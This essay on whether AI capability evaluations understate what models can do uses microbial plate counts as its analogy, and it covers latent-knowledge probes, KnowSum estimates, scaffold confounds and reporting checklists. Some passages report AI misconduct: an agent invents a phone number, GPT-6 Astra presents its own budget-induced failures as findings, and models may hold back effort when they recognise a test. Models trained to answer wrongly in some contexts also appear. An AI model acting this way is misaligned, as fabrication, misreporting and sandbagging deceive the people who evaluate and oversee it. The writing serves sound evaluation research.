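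One such factor is an extra demand in the task. Researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence. They can also skip the question and compare the probabilities the model gives the two sentences. Hu and Frank found that models often did better on the direct comparison. A model may therefore follow a grammatical rule but do badly at answering questions about it.

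Giving a model too little computation can also hide its competence. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model called Huginn, which can repeat its internal calculations before producing a word. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

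Their other factor is interference inside the model. In one experiment, a small model learned a general method for modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, but the answers it had memorised still lowered its score on new problems. The score improved when further training removed those answers.

It is often hard to say which factors are auxiliary. Webb and colleagues had found that language models matched or beat the average person on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting letter positions, which models do badly unless they can run code.

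Millière and Rathkopf suggest counting the cause of a failure as auxiliary if it lies outside the parts that produce success in normal circumstances. But people also have to keep track of positions to solve these puzzles, so someone could reasonably regard that as part of the skill. Without an agreed boundary, a defender of the model could excuse any failure by calling the missing skill auxiliary.

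Testers can at least measure how much the disputed skill matters by doing that part of the task for the model. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, uses "natural capability" for a model's unaided performance and "intrinsic capability" for its performance when the tester supplies correct answers to the preliminary steps. Suppose a model solves 30% of the shuffled puzzles alone and 85% when the tester numbers the letters. This would show that counting was a large obstacle, but not whether counting should be considered part of analogy.

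### Estimating what has not yet appeared

Ecologists have methods for estimating how many species a survey missed. The same methods work for any collection of distinct items. In 1976, Efron and Thisted used them to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew but never wrote.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each naming a theorem, and 80 theorems appear exactly once. Each of those 80 answers would have named a new theorem even if it had come after the other 999. The next answer should therefore have about an 8% chance (80 in 1,000) of naming a new theorem. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953.

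It predicts how often new theorems will appear, but not how many remain. For that, the statistician Anne Chao used the number of items seen twice as well:

Unseen items ≥ f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

Here f₁ is the number of items seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. If 80 theorems appeared once and 40 appeared twice, at least 80² ÷ (2 × 40) = 80 theorems remain unseen. If the 1,000 answers named 250 different theorems, the model could name at least 330, and the test showed at most 76% of them.

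The formula comes from the chances of seeing a single item. If an item appears λ times on average in a survey of this size, and its appearances are independent, its chance of not appearing is about e^(−λ), of appearing once λe^(−λ), and of appearing twice λ²e^(−λ) ÷ 2. The square of the chance of one appearance is twice the product of the other two chances. If all items are equally common, the expected counts obey the same rule, so f₁² = 2 × f₀ × f₂, where f₀ is the number unseen. If some items are rarer, f₀ must be larger than this equation gives, so the formula gives a minimum.

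### How many theorems does a model know?

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied this approach to language models with a method they call KnowSum. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times for a list of 20 theorems, encouraging variety and less familiar names. They checked the answers against Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites, and treated names that led to the same page as one theorem. They then used the number of theorems that appeared once, twice and so on to estimate how many more would appear in 100 times as many answers.

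These are some of the results when they counted only items with "theorem" in the name:

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o but was estimated to know fewer in total. Li and colleagues consider the ranking by estimated total more plausible because ChatGPT-4o was trained on more text.

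According to the paper's summary, models typically express 20% to 50% of their estimated knowledge, but the results range from 10% to 100%. For the theorems, only one of the nine models fell between 20% and 50%, and seven were higher.

Some of the lowest shares also come from tasks that hardly measure hidden knowledge. In one task, researchers gave each model 340 biomedical questions and, for every correct answer, counted the subject keywords attached to the relevant documents. These keywords made up only 10% to 15% of the estimated total. But new questions would add new keywords whether or not the models had hidden knowledge.

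Predicting so far ahead is also risky. Li and colleagues give the basic formula for the number of new items in t times as many further answers:

New items = t × f₁ − t² × f₂ + t³ × f₃ − …

For small values of t, this works well. With the figures above and t = 0.1, the first two terms give 8 − 0.4, or about eight new theorems in the next 100 answers. With t = 100, they give 8,000 − 400,000, a negative count, which is useless. KnowSum therefore gives later terms much less weight and drops all terms after a chosen one, usually the eighth.

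Even with this smoothing, small irregularities in the counts can change the estimate a great deal. With eight terms and t = 100, each theorem that appeared exactly three times adds about 52 unseen theorems to the estimate, while each that appeared four times subtracts about 65. These effects partly cancel if the counts change smoothly from one frequency to the next.

Li and colleagues tested the method by hiding part of their data and predicting it. The predictions were accurate, but for at most three times as many further answers, not 100 times as many. They also found that the estimates levelled off at about t = 80. This is weak evidence that the estimates had reached a true total, because the weights approach fixed values as t grows, so the estimates would level off however much knowledge the model contained.

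A more basic limit is that the method estimates only what the same prompt would produce if the tester kept repeating it. Its estimate of the number of theorems a small Llama knew was more than six times its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models of early 2025. This is more likely because Claude kept naming the same popular theorems than because it knew fewer. When Li and colleagues gave clearer instructions and asked for 20 theorems instead of 10, both the number seen and the estimated total rose. The models' knowledge had not changed, so the earlier estimate can't have included everything they knew.

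A microbiologist who counted the types of colony on standard agar could use the same formulas to estimate how many more types would appear on further plates. The estimate would not include SAR11, because it never forms colonies on that medium. Similarly, a theorem that a model could prove if someone stated it, but would never name in a list, does not affect KnowSum's counts.

KnowSum also needs separate items that a program can recognise and check. Li and colleagues acknowledge that naming a theorem is different from understanding it. They also acknowledge that the method would be hard to apply to proof techniques, since one proof may combine several.

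### Asking the model

Li and colleagues decide against simply asking a model how many theorems it knows, because models' answers to such questions are often inconsistent or exaggerated. Training a model to report honestly on itself might help, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what such training can guarantee.

In their example, a model learns to judge whether programs are correct, and an engineer marks its judgements. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, the model could learn either to report whether a program is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. Both approaches earn full marks until a program has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the training method doesn't favour one of two models that do equally well, it may produce either.

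Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest model. Such training may still work in practice, since the proof doesn't show how likely it is to fail. They count a model as honest if it gives its best guess, so even an honest model may be wrong about its own abilities.

### Reading a model's internal states

At each stage of processing a text, a language model produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a small program that looks for particular information in them. The usual kind, a linear probe, calculates:

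p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function turns the result into a probability. Researchers set w and b using examples with known answers. A probe is the closest thing testers have to a microscope because it doesn't need the model to produce the right answer.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for facts that three small models contained but did not express. They asked roughly 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then scored the answers with the probe and with the model's output probabilities, and measured how often each method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one.

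One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma-2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The candidates included two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The output probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, and the probe did so in all eight. Yet the model never produced "Volvo Buses", the answer in the researchers' database, in 1,000 attempts.

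Across the three models, the probe's score was on average 40% higher than the best score from the outputs. It was 57% higher for Gemma-2 and 14% higher for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. Repeated sampling and KnowSum would both have missed these answers.

The practical gain was smaller, with average accuracy rising from 21.2% to 23.7% when the researchers used the probe to choose among the sampled answers. When they added the correct answer to the list wherever it was missing, accuracy rose to 32.0%. Recognising an answer is easier than producing it, so even the 32.0% result doesn't show that the models could have given those answers unaided.

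Probes can also find correct answers in models that have learned to give wrong ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it named Bob. They trained probes only on prompts that named Alice, then used them on prompts that named Bob. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. The case was favourable because the researchers had taught each model both the right answers and the mistakes.

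A probe that seems to detect hidden knowledge may only be responding to clues in the answer's wording. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that, on answers that models had written themselves, a simple program using ten features of the visible text did at least as well as probes. The researchers then designed a task without such clues, judging where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's output 0.59, where guessing would score 0.5. On long paths, they scored 0.58 and 0.54, and the researchers concluded that the model was concealing essentially nothing. Probes can therefore find hidden knowledge even under careful controls, but they may also exaggerate it.

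Information in a hidden state may also play no part in the model's answers. Researchers can test this by copying a hidden state from one run into another, a method called patching. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes patching states from runs where a model wrote out its reasoning into runs where it had to answer immediately. On average, 17% of the states from a Llama model and 28% from a Qwen model produced the correct answer. Those states clearly contained information the model could use, but they came from runs with written reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that the information was already there when the model answered immediately.

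A more serious problem with using probes to count abilities is that a probe detects only what its training examples taught it to detect, whereas a DNA stain marks even cells of species that nobody has grown or named. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on questions of the same four kinds, whose answers they already had. To cover all of a model's abilities, a tester would first need a list of them, which nobody has.

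Probes also transfer poorly to harder problems. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes for whether a statement is true became much less reliable when judging the statement took a few steps of reasoning. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that when a probe fails, the information may be absent or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

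## Does the argument from microbes to models hold?

Because nobody can count a model's abilities, nobody can check directly what share of them a test misses. Someone who suspects that the share is large may argue from microbiology instead, in five steps:

1. On a standard plate, a microbe formed no colonies.
2. Under other conditions the microbe grew, although nothing about the microbe itself had changed.
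3. Its failure on the plate therefore did not show that it could not grow.
4. AI evaluations also use standard protocols that cover a narrow range of conditions.
5. AI evaluations therefore also understate what models can do.

### Where the argument breaks

SAR11, which grew in sterile seawater after 12 years of failed attempts, fits the first two steps about as well as any microbe could. But step 1 is less certain than it looks, because SAR11 grows so sparsely that it may have grown unnoticed in earlier experiments that researchers recorded as failures.

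AI testers can make the same mistake. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath tiers 1 to 4, and models' scores rose, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Presumably, some correct answers had been marked wrong because the answer key was faulty.

Step 2 also holds for models if the tester changes only the prompt, budget or scaffold, but not if the tester fine-tunes the model, because fine-tuning changes its parameters.

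Step 3 follows from the first two steps, because whatever has happened must be possible, but step 3 is easy to forget. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe giving models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. One task was to run a pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then treated the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

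Step 4 is true of many evaluations. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* notes that testers often allow only a modest budget and a single submission, and compares this to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. But whether a protocol is too narrow depends on the task. A budget of 16,000 tokens is tiny for a research problem, yet it was enough for HealthBench, where scores stayed flat as the budget grew.

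Step 5 does not follow. Steps 3 and 4 show only that a failed AI test, like an empty plate, is inconclusive. To conclude that the tests understate ability, we also need to know that models have abilities that appear only under conditions the tests leave out. Microbiologists showed the equivalent for cells by growing some of the missing ones. Their work is not evidence about models, so the evidence has to come from experiments on models, and once those exist, the microbe results add no further support.

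A defender of the argument could reply that an analogy does not have to be a proof, since it is reasonable to expect a shared cause to have a shared effect. Both kinds of test have at least one cause of understated results in common, because both stop at a fixed limit, whether of days or of tokens. But this reasoning has little to do with biology, since it applies equally to a marathon that closes its finish line after four hours and misses slower runners who would have finished.

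Other causes of the plate count anomaly apply poorly to models. For example, nothing in a language model corresponds to the peroxide that forms when laboratories heat agar and phosphate together. The famous microbial cases are also a biased sample, because researchers seldom publish failed attempts to grow a microbe. Successes like SAR11 therefore can't show how often a failure hides an ability.

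### Sometimes, systematically, or two-hundredfold?

The claim that AI evaluations understate ability could mean that they do so sometimes, systematically, or by as much as plate counts understate the number of cells.

Standard tests certainly do sometimes understate what models can do. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised text-davinci-002's score on simple arithmetic problems by 61 points, and we don't need an argument about microbes to interpret that result.

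An error is systematic if some feature of the test pushes results in one direction, so that adding more tasks of the same kind does not average it away. AISI argues that fixed token budgets cause this kind of error because they cut off the longest tasks first, and its evidence is good for the tasks it studied. Each tenfold increase in the time a task takes a person multiplies the number of tokens needed by about five to ten. Work that takes a person a week can require billions of tokens. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours.

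This relationship comes only from hacking and software tasks, and individual tasks vary widely around it. AISI's finding that newer models gain more from large budgets is also an average. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. The evidence supports a systematic effect for long tasks on which a model can check its own work, but not for benchmarks in general.

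Nothing supports the claim that the gap is as large for models as for microbes. The median plate recovered 0.5% of cells, so the microscope count was 200 times the plate count. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so a model scoring 50% could at most double its score, and only a model scoring 0.5% or less could increase its score 200-fold.

Time horizons have no such ceiling, but the largest increases AISI reports for a budget 20 times as large are about six- or sevenfold. Even those figures are not comparable with the 200, because they measure the length of the tasks a model can finish, whereas the plate count measures a share of cells.

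### Tests that overstate ability

Few errors inflate a plate count. A stray microbe from the air can add a colony, but a laboratory can estimate how often that happens by incubating some plates without a sample. A plate count is therefore usually a safe lower bound on the number of living cells. A benchmark score is a less reliable lower bound on a model's capabilities, because several common errors raise it.

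In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) describe two ways benchmarks can overstate a model's abilities. Test questions can leak into a model's training text, word for word or as close paraphrases. Developers can also optimise a model for a benchmark, because any task defined precisely enough to mark automatically can also be trained on. For example, a model that always guesses will score better on multiple-choice medical questions than one that admits uncertainty, but it may give worse advice to doctors.

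Errors in both directions can affect the same score. Suppose a model can work out 30 of a benchmark's 100 problems under the test's conditions and another 10 with a larger budget, and that it repeats answers from its training text for 15 of the remaining 60. It scores 45%, which is higher than the 40% it can work out, even though the test missed ten problems it could have solved with the larger budget.

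A correct answer may also come from the wrong method. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a post based on a 2025 lecture, describes an experiment with puzzles that require finding the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The researchers asked three reasoning models and human volunteers to state the rule as well as draw the answer. When the models drew the right grid, they gave the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The gap suggests that accuracy alone overstated how well the models had grasped the ideas behind the puzzles. This evidence is not conclusive, because a stated rule may differ from the process that produced the grid.

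Benchmarks can also be misleading about how well models do ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported tests of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% against the employee standard, 17 points lower than Fable 5.2.

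Tests of real work also have protocols and can miss abilities in the same way. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that in an earlier attempt to automate a researcher's job, the researcher spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task and could have done much more to improve the results. The October tests left out a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. That was sensible if the aim was to find what models still could not do, but removing a task that a model can usually do lowers its average score.

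An experiment by Kapoor and colleagues shows how the same test can understate or overstate what a model can do. They asked an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to publish an iPhone app. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it to Apple's App Store in about 45 minutes, using $25 worth of tokens, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times. Four times this was because of Apple's rules, a software crash or the researchers' own requirement to approve the release. The other time, the agent had lost track of login details it already had.

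An automatic benchmark might have recorded any of these interruptions as a failure, although only one reflected a weakness in the agent. But a benchmark that counted Apple's approval as complete success would have missed that the finished app's sound switch did nothing and that its screenshot in the store had visible formatting errors.

These upward errors mean that not every score can be read as a lower bound, but they affect experiments on token budgets less, because those experiments compare the same model on the same problems. If the model repeats a leaked answer at both budgets, the leak raises both scores equally, so the difference between them doesn't change. A score can therefore overstate the model's overall ability even though the token budget hides some of it. A score can also overpredict how well the model would do office work while understating what it could do on the benchmark.

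### Conditions that do the task

The software around a model can do the work that a test is supposed to measure, whereas a cell fed by a growth medium must still divide on its own.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found an extreme case when they audited ComtradeBench. This benchmark asks a model to collect trade records from a simulated online service that sometimes returns errors, duplicates and rows of totals. In the original version, the scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and totals, and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude, two leading models from different developers, both scored 97.5 out of 100, while a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

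The marking was also flawed. It checked the form of the submission and the accompanying log but did not compare the records with the correct ones, so a set of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set.

Zhang and colleagues changed the scaffold and the marking separately to see what each contributed. In the reduced scaffold, the model had to make all the decisions and write out the records itself. The new marking used this formula:

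F₁ = 2 × correct records submitted ÷ (records submitted + records that should have been submitted)

If there are 100 true records and a model submits 100, of which 80 are right, F₁ is 160 ÷ 200, or 0.8. The table shows average scores from five runs in each condition for four of the seven models on the task with duplicates.

| Model | Original scaffold, original marking | Original scaffold, F₁ | Reduced scaffold, original marking | Reduced scaffold, F₁ |
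|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.000 |

The models' real differences became clear only when the researchers changed both the scaffold and the marking. Better marking alone made no difference, because every model submitted identical files with the original scaffold. When the researchers reduced the scaffold but kept the original marking, the models' scores differed, but Llama still got more than half marks for records that were all wrong.

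They conclude from this that a score can be credited to a model only if the model makes every decision the benchmark claims to measure. If the scaffold makes some of them, the tester should either return those decisions to the model or attribute the score to the model and scaffold together. The model's choices must also vary and affect the outcome. In an intermediate version of ComtradeBench, the model's only relevant decision was whether to retry or skip after an error. It never skipped in 120 runs, so the test could not measure how well it made that decision.

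Moving work from the scaffold to the model can also hide abilities, because the test may end up measuring how well the model copies data. In the reduced version, a model had to copy out the whole set of records, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakest models' scores of zero to this copying rather than to poor decisions about errors. They excluded another task because it required 750 rows, more than a model could fit into one submission.

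ComtradeBench is one artificial benchmark, and its faults are probably unusual. When Zhang and colleagues checked τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, its marking correctly rejected both wrong answers and damaged database records. Switching between the benchmark's four built-in scaffolds still changed a model's score by up to 0.267, or four tasks out of 15. Since each model tried each task only once per scaffold, chance could explain much of that difference.

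A higher score with a new scaffold is therefore not enough to complete step 2 of the argument from microbes. In Starace's tests on GAIA, Opus gained up to 28 points when the scaffold and tools changed. The new search tool may have done some of the searching and reading that Opus had to do through a browser before, though it did not answer the questions itself. The gain shows what Opus can do with that tool, but whether it also shows a hidden ability depends on whether the tester meant to measure browser use.

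This objection largely doesn't apply to a larger token budget, because the extra tokens contain no part of the solution and the model still determines how they are used.

### When feedback supplies the answer

Telling a model whether its answer is correct can give the answer away, depending on how many plausible answers there are and how many tries the model gets.

In half of the runs in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, models received feedback on whether each of up to 999 submissions was right. In those runs, a model could solve 99.9% of AIME problems without doing any mathematics, by trying the whole numbers from 0 upwards. It would need at most four tries for a four-option question. But random guesses at programming problems almost never pass the tests.

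Between these extremes, feedback can make up for a model's inability to pick the right answer. If a model can narrow a question to five answers, one of them correct, but cannot pick it out, it will still succeed within five tries if the tester marks each one right or wrong. The tester has then made the final selection for it.

*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines* describes Clever Hans, a German horse who appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed if the questioner did not know the answer or if Hans could not see the questioner's face. Questioners were accidentally showing Hans when to stop through small changes in their expressions. A model gets much the same signal from a test that indicates when it has reached the right answer and then ends the run.

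The runs without feedback work like hiding the questioner's face. On Humanity's Last Exam, about 16 of the 25 points that models gained from further attempts depended on the feedback. But the control is incomplete, because a run without feedback still earned credit if any of its answers was correct, so the marker picked out the right answer for the model. A stricter control would count only the answer the model chose as final.

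Giving a model feedback during a test is fair if the real task provides it. A programmer can run tests, and a hacker can see whether a login worked, so a model that needs those signals is using information it would have outside the laboratory. But someone who asks an obscure question about ancient languages usually can't tell the model which of its answers is right.

### A subject that may recognise the test

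A model may recognise a test and behave differently, which bacteria on a plate do not do. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they were evaluating it, partly because hiding this from capable models is becoming impractical. They argue that success shows a capability whether or not the model knew about the test. This is a good argument, since knowing about the test could not by itself have got an app through Apple's review. But a failure is harder to interpret, because a model that recognised the test might not have tried its best.

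Knowledge of the test may also have affected how the agent worked. The researchers had said they would judge it on avoidable requests for help. To fill in the phone number field on Apple's form, the agent invented a number instead of asking for one. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their instructions encouraged this.

### Seconds and weeks

Microbiologists often wait weeks to learn whether a change has worked. Connon and Giovannoni incubated their wells for three weeks, and Salcher and colleagues waited six to eight. A tester can try a new prompt on a short question in seconds. Even if each run took an hour, a tester could complete about 1,000 in six weeks by doing them one after another, and far more in parallel.

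This should make hidden abilities in models easier to find. It also makes repeated failure more informative if the tester has varied the conditions widely. SAR11 remained uncultured for 12 years partly because each attempt was slow. In a model with many users, an ability is unlikely to stay hidden that long if a short change of wording could reveal it.

The advantage shrinks for long tasks. Kapoor and colleagues report that an experiment in which Claude agents built a C compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, took two weeks and cost about $20,000. Hardly anyone will repeat such a test under dozens of conditions. Testers also have less time with each model than microbiologists have with each microbe. Epoch AI had published results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by 23 October 2026, and published results for their successors on 17 November. Microbiologists could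 still find SAR11 in the sea after 12 years, but a tester who needs even one year to find the right conditions may be studying a model that few people still use.

### One model, many organisms

A water sample contains many kinds of organism with different needs, so a medium that suits one may not grow another. Microbiologists would not expect the recipe for SAR11 to grow most of the other missing cells. A model is a single system with many abilities, so one condition can affect many of them at once. A very small token budget, for example, can lower scores on mathematics, programming and hacking tests together. When Greenblatt and colleagues gave their locked models demonstrations in one subject, the models often recovered abilities in others.

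Finding one hidden ability in a model may therefore be better evidence of others than growing one new microbe is. But it does not justify a general correction to test scores. The same budget increase that raised models' scores on FrontierMath did not raise them on HealthBench, so a tester cannot add the gain from one benchmark to the score on another.

The comparison works better if the model corresponds to a single strain instead of a whole water sample. The strain's genome corresponds to the model's parameters, the growth conditions to the test protocol, and growth to success on a task. SAR11 grew under some conditions and not others with the same genome, just as a model can fail with one budget and succeed with another. But the 0.5% figure doesn't apply to this version, because it describes a mixture of thousands of strains on one plate.

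## What should testers report when a model fails?

Water laboratories kept using plate counts after bacteriologists realised how many bacteria the counts missed. The laboratories mainly wanted to know whether water was clean and whether filters worked, and an incomplete count was enough for that. But a count was useful only to someone who knew how the laboratory had obtained it, and the same is true of a model's score.

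### A useful count that was never a total

*The history and use of HPC in drinking-water quality management* (Payment, Sartory and Reasoner, 2003) describes how Robert Koch proposed a limit of 100 colonies per ml for judging water sources and the filters that cleaned them. A plate can serve this purpose without growing all the bacteria in the water. If a filter removes 99% of the bacteria that form colonies, it probably removes most of the others too, including any that cause disease.

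In 1904, the American bacteriologists Prescott and Winslow wrote in a textbook that the usual methods revealed "only a very small fraction" of the bacteria in water. Another medium grew 2 to 20 times as many as the standard one. They still defended the standard medium because its fixed composition let laboratories compare results and because it suited the fast-growing sewage bacteria they wanted to detect.

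Growing more of the bacteria in a sample could make the test less useful. French laboratories incubated their plates longer and got higher counts, but American bacteriologists thought the longer incubation obscured the difference between good water and bad. Suppose clean water holds 10 fast-growing and 500 slow-growing bacteria per ml, and polluted water holds 400 fast and 500 slow. A short incubation gives counts of 10 and 400, a 40-fold difference. A long one gives 510 and 900, less than a twofold difference.

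The American standard later became more flexible. According to *Heterotrophic plate count methodology in the United States*, the first edition of the manual *Standard Methods*, in 1905, specified gelatin plates kept at 20°C for 48 hours. The 1960 edition introduced the term "standard plate count". In 1985, the 16th edition renamed the count the "heterotrophic plate count", after organisms that need organic carbon, and added low-nutrient media. Laboratories can now incubate plates at 20°C, 28°C or 35°C for 24 hours to seven days. Low-nutrient media, lower temperatures and longer incubation give higher counts for most water samples.

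The new name does not mean that the test counts all heterotrophs. Allen, Edberg and Reasoner (2004), in *Heterotrophic plate count bacteria*, point out that nobody can know what percentage of them a given method counts. In one comparison they cite, two combinations of medium and plating technique gave 100 and 3,900 CFU per ml at 22°C. Standard Methods therefore tells laboratories to compare only results from the same procedure and medium.

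Under British guidance, changes in the count matter more than the count itself. European rules require "no abnormal change", but Payment and colleagues found no official definition of that phrase. Some British water companies investigated when a count exceeded 10 CFU per ml, while others waited until it exceeded 1,000.

### One cap for comparing models

AISI made a similar choice for its hacking tasks, where a cap of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold make models comparable but understate what they can do. It also sets a good example by stating the conditions behind its result. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in its test. Shortened to "Claude can do 16 minutes of hacking", the result would sound like a fixed limit of the model.

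A token cap favours short tasks, but a tester worried about serious cyberattacks may care more about long ones. The standard water medium did not have this drawback, because it favoured the bacteria Prescott and Winslow were looking for. The cap can also distort comparisons between models, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. AISI now tests leading models at several token budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. This is much like the 1985 change to water testing, which kept the older methods available and added others.

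### What published papers leave out

Many published tests give readers too little information to judge what a failure means. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education, science and other fields. The study used a language model to extract information from the papers and checked samples of its output against human readings.

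Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure how far the tested models were behind the best ones available. Epoch AI calculates the index from many benchmarks, estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor subtracted the score of the best model tested from that of the best model publicly available at the time of the tests.

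The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers where it could be calculated. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The best available models improved by roughly 12.5 points a year over the period, so the gap equals about ten months of progress.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a test date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year reduces the median to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model listed on the index, the median was 3.52 points, or a little over three months of progress. Those papers may not be typical, since medical researchers were much more likely to give a date than researchers who tested programming. There is good evidence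 that researchers usually test models behind the best available, but weaker evidence that the typical gap is as large as ten points.

Testing an older model does not necessarily understate what that model can do, but it is a mistake to extend its failure to AI in general. A microbiologist would make the same mistake if they plated one strain, saw no growth, and concluded that bacteria do not grow. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about "AI" or language models as a class instead of about the models tested.

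Unreported test conditions are closer to the plate count problem. Of 524 papers with readable full text on reasoning models, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on. Of papers on models that could use tools, 5.6% reported whether the model had any. Prompting methods were reported much more often (71.9%), although prompt wording now affects strong models less than budgets and tools do.

These figures do not show that any paper reached the wrong conclusion, because Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat the tests with newer models or different settings. They also found that papers with negative conclusions did not lag further behind the best models than papers with positive ones, contrary to what they had expected.

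The proposed VERSIO-AI checklist has 13 items, including the exact model version, the test date, the prompt, the tools, the scaffold, the reasoning effort and the number of runs. Journals would reject a paper without review if it omitted any of three items: the exact version, whether reasoning was on, and whether the paper claims to describe the best AI available or only a particular class of model. Reporting all three would take about two sentences. The rejection rule is still unsettled, because the checklist's separate specification bases rejection on the version and the test date instead.

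The checklist would make it much easier to see what a researcher tested. But none of its 13 headings covers two things a reader needs to know to interpret a failure: whether the score was still rising when the test ended, and whether the researcher had shown that the test could detect a success.

### Reporting zero

In *BAM Chapter 3*, part of the US Food and Drug Administration's laboratory manual, Maturin and Peeler (2001) sensibly tell food analysts to report an empty plate as a count below a limit, not as zero. If 1 ml of a 1:100 dilution grows no colonies, the food may still contain some bacteria, so the analyst reports fewer than 100 per gram. An example in the same chapter uses a more cautious limit of 2,500. Analysts record a contaminated or otherwise spoiled plate as a "laboratory accident".

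AI testers can likewise record interrupted attempts, such as those in Starace's scaffold experiment, separately from failures. If all the attempts run properly and all fail, the tester can calculate an upper limit on the success rate. A model with a success rate of p fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After five failures, a model could still have a success rate as high as 45%. This upper limit falls to 26% after ten failures, 14% after 20 and 3% after 100. It applies only to the same task under the same protocol, so even 1,000 failures with a small token budget would not give an upper limit for a larger budget.

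### Whether the score was still rising

Testers should report scores at several token budgets. AISI treats a score that is still rising at the largest budget as a lower bound. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by finding the point at which extra tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. This would help testers distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that ran out of tokens.

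A flat line can mislead if the test records only complete success. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who tried 5, 10 and 20 million would have seen zero completions and might have concluded that more tokens made no difference. AISI also counts how many of the attack's 32 steps a model completes, which can reveal progress long before the first full success.

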